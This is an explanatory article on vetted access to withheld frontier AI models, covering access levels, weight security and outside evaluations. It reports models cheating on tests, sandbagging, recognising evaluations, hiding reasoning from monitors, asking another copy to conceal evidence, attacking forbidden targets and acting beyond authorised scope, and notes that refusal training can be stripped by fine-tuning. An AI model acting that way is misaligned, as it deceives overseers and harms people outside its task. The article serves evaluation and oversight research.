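# Vetted access to withheld frontier AI models for researchers and governments

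## What a withheld model is and what vetted access means

A withheld model is a finished or nearly finished AI model that its developer does not offer to the general public. Under vetted access, the developer lets chosen outsiders use the model, such as safety researchers, companies that test AI systems, security firms and government agencies. They usually work through a channel the developer controls and do not receive the files that make up the model.

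For some years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies launched models by opening them to anyone who signed up. That changed in 2026. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports in its overview *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of the launch event, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations. In November, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that some staff doubt whether the public should ever get them.

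### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a long answer takes thousands of rounds.

The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* puts their count in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. The model turns input text into probabilities through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, while activations change with every input.

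Training sets the weights. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes an error, usually L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. It then computes the gradient, ∂L/∂w, for each weight w, which measures how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the error, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety testers can also compute gradients for the input instead of the weights, to find which changes to a prompt would push the model towards an answer it normally refuses.

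Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to catch dangerous plans, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave their reasoning out or write a misleading version of it.

Developers protect a model with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, which changes the weights themselves. Filters are separate programs that read prompts and answers and block some of them. Through account monitoring, the developer watches what each customer does over time and closes accounts that break the rules. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters or monitoring, and refusal training offers little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that researchers have removed refusal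 training with relatively few fine-tuning examples while keeping the model's full capabilities.

The developer can also loosen the layers. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, to measure what they can do. According to a Reuters report published by TechCentral as *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Anthropic's Fable 5, built for the public, and its restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. In such cases, vetted users mainly get fewer restrictions rather than a more capable model.

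### Why developers withhold models

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market because it feared misuse. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. A footnote there adds that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so lifting it would also be at the company's discretion.

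OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra with its safety work unfinished. The company's head of safety systems said the model did not meet its standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

Theft is another concern. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states among those who might try to steal one. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes an earlier study of weight security, which found that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented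 theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The concern therefore rests mostly on assessments of the defences. These are weaker evidence than a list of incidents would be, although a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

How much vetting helps depends on why the model was withheld. If the concern is misuse, choosing users carefully addresses it directly. If the model itself misbehaves, it may still harm a trustworthy user, although safety researchers are also the people best placed to study the fault. If the concern is theft, each additional user slightly increases the risk.

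All of these reasons are mixed with commercial interest. Xataka notes that OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, a rival developer. Restricting access protects a company's lead as well as the public, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive mattered.

Withholding a model also leaves considerable danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills traces the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

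### The sealed facility and its exceptions

A developer that worried about theft above all would keep its strongest model in a highly secure facility and sell smaller, weaker models trained on its outputs (distillation). A thief who stole one of these would not get the strongest model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, perhaps the data centre that trained it and a few others, under extremely strong security. The paper's purpose is to let other parties monitor all use of a model, but the same security would also protect against theft.

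Such a facility may not be available today. According to the same paper, security that holds against the most capable states could take many years to build. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a looser version already under discussion, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get limited access to them through products for business, science and mathematics.

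Every channel for outside users, even vetted ones, is an exception to this strategy. A facility with no outside users can, in principle, operate without an external connection, but one that answers outside queries needs that connection. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists integration with external networks among the reasons deployed models are prime targets. Encryption protects weights in storage but not during use. Anthropic explains that the machine has to decrypt them fully to answer a query, because computing on encrypted weights is still too slow at this scale. Someone can also train another model on the answers once they leave the facility, and a third party might steal a user's login.

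The size of the exception depends on what data goes out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that, because weights are very large files, a cap on outgoing data might stop an attacker from removing them even after a complete break-in, while still letting the service answer users. As a rough estimate, one trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. A thousand-token answer in English takes about four kilobytes, so it would take half a billion answers to send out that much data. A few hundred vetted researchers reading text would receive far less.

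A data cap tight enough to prevent theft of the weights would also stop research that requires activations, unless researchers exported something smaller than the raw data. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 activations per token in each, the activations for a thousand tokens take up two gigabytes at two bytes per number. A thousand such requests would equal the size of the weights. The cap also does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

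### From GPT-2 to structured access

The idea of a controlled channel grew out of an argument about publishing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and released only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. The next two sizes followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, came nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of this staged release, reports minimal evidence of misuse in that time. It also reports that students at two universities had replicated the model on their own, which shows that withholding a model could delay access to its capabilities only briefly.

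Four universities and institutes got early access to the larger versions. They signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, or used a secure interface to draw samples from it, or both. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. This was vetted access to a withheld model on a very small scale, and it took "extensive negotiation" with each partner.

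In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let approved users query the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. It considered some uses generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Because the model ran on machines OpenAI controlled, the company could watch for violations and cut off users' access.

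Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named the practice "structured access" and developed the theory behind it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction that prevents harmful use and also prevents the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that software, such as a file of weights, is both information that people can copy and a tool that does work. A developer who can only choose which information to publish has no good option between releasing too little for people to use the tool and releasing enough for them to use it without limits. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could do nothing with it or found substitute code online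 and had the complete chatbot. Published information is also impossible to recall and easy to pass on. A remote interface lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to copy it.

Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access by this standard, because people could modify the copies they downloaded, and because model size is a crude control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything. His judgment seems right for the public release, but the sampling interface for partners was close to what he later recommended.

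Vetted access fails if the model's weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that people who download a model can use it freely but have no say over what others do with it, and that a freely available technology often helps those who are already powerful. His example is handcuffs, whose availability has not spread the power of arrest. This is a fair answer about open publication, but it does not show that developers will choose their users well, and Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies may have to set the terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had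 already proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. Five years later, according to Xataka, companies still make these decisions by criteria that outsiders cannot audit. But governments have begun to intervene. In June 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request.

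### Output, internals and information

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "access to a model."

Access to output means being able to send a model inputs and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this, because it yields concrete evidence about how the specific system behaves. But testers cannot try every input, and when they see a refusal, they cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

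Access to internals means full or partial access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and to fine-tuning. There are many levels between only querying a model and fully controlling it. A researcher with access to internals can study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to find out whether it has a dormant harmful ability.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about the model, such as documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Evaluators can use it to determine whether an exam's questions were already in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless.

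These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most. Someone who holds all the weights still cannot assess the training data, and someone with every internal document cannot run a single prompt. The risks also differ, since answers can be used for distillation, internals bring an outsider closer to a working copy, and documents may reveal how the model was made even if the weights never leave the developer. Anthropic writes of Mythos Preview that the company "provided the model to various external groups", but readers can learn little from such a statement without knowing which kind of access the groups had. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without that knowledge.

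Whether an access arrangement is worth having depends on how much research value it preserves and how much exposure it adds. Its research value is judged against what the same researcher could do with the weights on her own machines. Exposure is the extra chance that someone steals, copies or misuses the model, compared with a model that nobody outside the developer can reach. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests that research value and exposure rise together because stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, resources aside. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, thought that research could make the two less closely tied. He proposed that researchers send in their code and get back only the results, so that they could study a model's inner workings without seeing the values of its weights.

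## The levels of access, from queries to full internals

In 2023, it was still largely unclear what a controlled channel should return to a researcher. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) addressed this with a principle of minimal sufficient access, under which researchers get the least access that still lets them do their project. The developer therefore starts from the research question. A researcher counting how often a model gives wrong medical advice needs only its answers, but finding where in the model the error arises requires seeing its internal computation.

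### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety, starting from the publications of five AI organisations since 2020 and adding papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had got access to the model and what they had used. In 32 papers the researchers studied a model built by their own organisation, and in 22 they studied one with published weights. Only six papers relied on an API alone. Five of these were evaluations, which mostly measure behaviour, and none of the six was among the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how models work inside).

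Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly at universities, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access. Eight complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. In one published case, an analyst attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned that the developer had not used that method on it.

Counting papers shows what access researchers used, which may differ from what they would have used if they could, because projects abandoned for lack of access produce no papers. The interviews fill part of that gap, but they covered only 12 people. The finding that queries are enough for many evaluations is provisional, because the interviewees expected evaluators to need deeper access as models became more capable.

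The two recommended a "research API" with access to output probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and old versions kept available so others can repeat experiments. They left out reading and changing a model's internals, because that access is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. Researchers who are more trusted would get more sensitive access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and an independent board could decide on each project.

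In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An auditor's access would depend on the level the audit has to reach. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Going up the levels

Writers often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they don't agree on what the terms mean. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and settings but none of the model's internals, while most work on evaluations uses it for partial access to the internals. Asking what the researcher sends, what the system returns and what stays hidden is safer than relying on the labels.

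With filtered queries, a researcher sends prompts and receives answers, as a customer would. All safeguards stay on, so she learns little from a refusal about what the model could do. Query limits may also leave her with too few answers for sound statistics.

When she sends the same prompts to a version with its safeguards off, most of the refusals disappear. Developers can remove filters and refusal training separately, and some remove only the filters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that a version without filters was the deepest access Google DeepMind gave any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI and xAI also provided versions of GPT-5 and Grok 4 without refusal training. These details come largely from the companies' own survey answers.

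With access to the raw chain of thought, a researcher can also read the model's unedited reasoning. This reasoning can show that the model worked out a solution and then withheld it, which the answer alone would not reveal, but it does not show any computation the model doesn't write down.

Output probabilities show how close the model came to saying something else. Before each token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

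pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. A researcher with only query access sees just the token that the software drew. If a model would give a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, she would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, she can read the figure from a single run. This advantage shrinks for long answers, because many wordings can carry the same content. An outsider can also use the probabilities to help infer the model's size and architecture.

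In fine-tuning through an interface, the researcher uploads training examples and the developer's machines adjust the model's weights. She can then query the altered model but never sees the new weights. In the simplest form, the developer chooses the formula for the training error. A researcher who can supply her own formula, known as a custom loss function, can control what the model learns much more precisely.

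To get selected activations, a researcher sends a prompt and names the layers she wants, and the developer returns the numbers from those layers. Bucknall and Trager treat reading internals and changing them as separate permissions. They also note that she may not need to see the numbers. She can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its activations, while the values stay on the developer's machines. She can also set part of the model to zero and observe how its behaviour changes.

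With access to full activations and gradients, a researcher can inspect the whole computation, alter any intermediate result while the model runs, and use gradients to find which alterations produce a given behaviour. This work can still be done on the developer's servers, although someone with this much access has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model.

A researcher who has the weights can run the model on her own hardware, with any software she likes, without sending anything to the developer. She faces no quotas or logging, and nobody can withdraw the version she is studying. She still can't see the training data or the developer's internal documents.

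### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "adequate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means for a particular model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They describe access along three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The information covers training data, the deployed system's set-up, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. They use these dimensions to define three access levels.

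AL1 combines black-box access with basic information. Evaluators can query the model, a version without safeguards, and earlier versions saved during training. They can read the raw chain of thought and switch filters on or off. The developer gives them the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text), an outline of the sensitive topics in the training data, statements about its own test results, and figures on how well the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

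AL2 adds output probabilities, the filters' responses, control over how the software picks tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its own tests. This level is for models with a significant jump in capability.

AL3 adds full activations and gradients, custom loss functions and direct access to the filters. Evaluators also get a breakdown of the training data and the developer's complete test reports. AL3 is for the largest jumps, especially when the decision to release depends on the result. AL1 and AL2 each allow at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 allows more.

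| What the researcher has | What she sends | What comes back | What stays hidden | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered queries | Prompts | Answers and refusals | What the model could do without safeguards | AL1, which also requires the next two rows |
| Safeguards-off version | Prompts | Answers with few or no refusals | The reasoning behind them | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | Prompts | Unedited reasoning and answers | Computation the model does not write down | AL1 |
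| Output probabilities | Prompts, sometimes with answers to score | Probabilities of tokens | How the model arrived at them | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training examples, then prompts | Answers from the altered model | Old and new weights | AL2 |
| Selected activations | Prompts and a choice of layers | Numbers from those layers | Other layers and gradients | AL3 |
| Full activations and gradients | Prompts, loss functions and changes to internals | The complete computation | The file of weights, if the work runs remotely | AL3 |
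| Possession of the weights | Nothing | A working copy | Training data and internal documents | None |

Charnock and colleagues propose limiting the exposure by running even deep access through an API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. Evaluators would work from accounts that expire automatically, with permissions restricted to their task and a log of everything they do. Confidentiality agreements would cover what they learn. For the most sensitive documents, the developer could screen visitors and let them read only in a supervised room.

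Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 "clearly within reach" if such measures are in place. That seems plausible, since developers have already offered most of its parts separately. The case for AL3 is weaker because it rests largely on practice in other industries, such as banking and drug manufacturing, and they know of no outside evaluator who has tried white-box access on a closed model. They do not measure how much exposure any level adds.

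The levels also match current practice and the Code less closely than their labels suggest. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with current "best practice", yet they report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the 20 business days. They reserve activations and gradients for AL3, which they describe as beyond the state of the art. But the Code's text, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes both in its ordinary list of what evaluation teams should get "as appropriate". The Code also gives 20 days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, though Charnock and colleagues sometimes treat it as a requirement.

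Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. However, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had allowed one tester more than five weeks. This claim is hard to check because xAI did not name the tester and Charnock and colleagues relied on public information.

### An example: help with a dangerous laboratory task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a withheld model could help an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Specialists have written her 200 questions about the points where such work usually fails. The figures that follow are invented to show the reasoning.

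If the model answers most of the questions well through the ordinary interface, the researcher already has a worrying result, and deeper access would change it little. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the knowledge, it may be holding back, or the test may be faulty.

When the researcher's queries pass through the safety filters, the system refuses 150 of her 200 questions and answers 20 of the other 50 correctly. Without the refusals, the score would be 10% if the model knew none of the refused answers and 85% if it knew them all. She therefore learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model knows.

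The safeguards-off version answers all 200 questions and gets 90 right, or 45%, with a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation in which questions the specialists wrote, not the possibility that a better prompt could have raised the score.

She then reads the raw chain of thought for the 110 wrong answers. In 30 of them, the model had reached the right solution and then changed it or left it out. She now has reason to think the model can solve as many as 120 of the questions, or 60%.

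Output probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's accuracy more precisely. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time, ten sampled answers estimate that rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, while the probability of the correct option gives it directly. If the model reasons before answering, evaluators still need several runs, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it writes each time.

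She fine-tunes the model to test whether her prompts missed something. After she trains it on harmless laboratory questions, its score on the dangerous ones rises to 70%, so it evidently had much of the knowledge already. If she had trained it on the dangerous material itself, she could not have told whether she had uncovered an ability or taught it. Under the Code, evaluators should draw out at least as much as the relevant attacker could, so how much the higher score matters depends on the threat. A thief with the weights could reach 70%, while a vetted user without fine-tuning access could not easily do so.

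If the score had stayed low, she could have used activations and gradients to look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, or to change its internal state and see whether the score rose. A low score that held up under these checks would have been the strongest evidence she could get that the model lacked the ability, though not proof. Having the weights would have added little to that evidence, but it would have let her repeat the test later with better methods.

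The value of all these results also depends on how long she has access. In three days she can run the existing questions with a few standard prompts. If her software cuts off long answers and marks them wrong, she may not notice until the last afternoon, too late to run the test again. A low score after three days is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested, even with deep access.

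In three weeks she can fix the software, repeat the runs, try better prompts and read the failures properly. Charnock and colleagues still consider three weeks short, because they think evaluators with that little time usually cannot design new tests or build the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. But the developer may change the model during a longer test, and the results would then describe a version that nobody uses.

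Deeper access does not always make up for lost time. Output probabilities save time because she needs fewer samples, but fine-tuning requires her to prepare examples, train the model and test it again. With three days, she would do best to ask for the safeguards-off version, the raw chain of thought and the probabilities. Fine-tuning becomes worth requesting at three weeks, and a serious study of the activations would probably take longer.

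Even a perfect score would not show that an untrained person could do the work in a laboratory. Researchers test that with a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a safe stand-in for the task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies it assessed had run such trials on their flagship models. A trial needs only query access, but recruiting participants and running the laboratory work would be hard to fit into three weeks.

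## What outsiders can learn by querying a withheld model

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with almost every kind of access a developer can offer except access to the model's internals. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version with safeguards off, and the raw chain of thought through an API. It also sent updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its agent software.

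### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR wanted to find the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A strong model completes most of the short tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on the few long ones.

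METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

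| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not trust any of the three estimates. The first may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The second counts work the model did not do, and is far longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. The third leaves those attempts out, which removed all the data for several long tasks, so its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

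METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended more on OpenAI's figures than on METR's own measurements.

METR learned more from the test about the model's conduct. It saw the model cheat, and OpenAI disclosed other incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that such faults were easy to see, since OpenAI would then probably notice worse ones too. A later model with fewer visible faults could be better behaved or better at hiding them, and METR writes that a traditional test before release cannot determine which is true.

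OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing them. This requirement matters more for a model that stays withheld, because outputs stop being confidential under that clause once OpenAI releases the model. Even for a withheld model, another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

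### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

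Small differences between such scores mean little. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a later AISI report put Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Using the April figure for Mythos Preview instead would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

AISI's second test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model attacks from start to finish. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck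 in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. These results are consistent with true success rates of about 26% to 88% on "The Last Ones" and about 7% to 65% on "Cooling Tower", so the counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. But the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is a warning that test results can go out of date while a model's name stays the same.

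Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Even so, query access gave a government evidence it could use to advise companies while the model was still withheld.

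Some findings depend on testing a model without safeguards. AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters disabled and found that it attacked simulated targets outside its assigned scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI has also used this kind of access to assess biological risk, by having specialists try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert.

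Testing a model with its safeguards off can itself cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

Let C be the highest success rate a model could reach on a task with the best possible prompt, tools and budget. An evaluator who uses set-up e and budget b measures some lower rate S:

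S(e, b) ≤ C

However skilled the evaluator is, a measured score cannot exceed the model's true capability, C, unless chance or cheating inflates it. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt or stopped too soon.

The token budget alone makes a large difference to measured capability. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The leading models' time horizon, here the length of task they complete 80% of the time, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

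A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly with the time a person would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If Anthropic had limited AISI to 10 million per attempt, the institute would probably have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the attack.

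Quotas can distort a result even when the evaluator can afford more usage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens, costing $168, to break into a simulated network. At that price, ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $2,300. But the typical run took more than 15 hours, so a short access period could limit an evaluator as much as a small quota.

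AISI had spent five months building that test's network, called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra cracked it in all 12 attempts, although AISI had not planted a way into the network for the model to find. AISI described the results as showing the model's minimum capabilities.

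A test that establishes a model's minimum capability in a simulation does not establish its minimum capability in the real world. Zero Energy had no security team, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

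An evaluator can get closer to an upper bound by raising the budget until the score stops rising. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within its usual budget. A plateau makes a low score more convincing, but a better prompt or fine-tuning could still raise it.

### Models that recognise or game the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, underperform on purpose (sandbagging), or act more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September finding on GPT-6 Astra.

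Hiding the signs of a test from a model is difficult. AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its awareness of a test, but a researcher who can only send queries has to make the test more realistic.

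OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted easier, forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere, partly because of evaluation awareness.

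Models also cheat on tests other than METR's. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tasks unprompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases. On one task that a set-up error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

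AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores, and to the best of its knowledge those scores contain none. The review is slow, which makes it difficult for an outsider with only a week or two of access.

### What the raw chain of thought adds

Reading the raw chain of thought helps most with two problems of query-only testing, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, because a model may write that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reports that outside assessors found cases of sandbagging or scheming that might have been visible only in the chain of thought. It helps little with the problem that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, although it may show an evaluator that a run ended when the model was close to a solution.

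Reading a model's reasoning helps detect cheating only some of the time. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating, and sometimes considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about such actions. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Asking the models afterwards also worked poorly, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

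Reading a model's chain of thought may help outsiders less as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could sandbag without detection. It did so mostly under instruction, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so the result shows that Astra can evade monitoring but not that it tends to. Still, an outsider has less reason to trust an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra than one from Sol.

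Training could make this worse, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought. An outsider who can only query a model has to rely on the developer's statement about whether it was trained this way.

### The withheld model as a research tool

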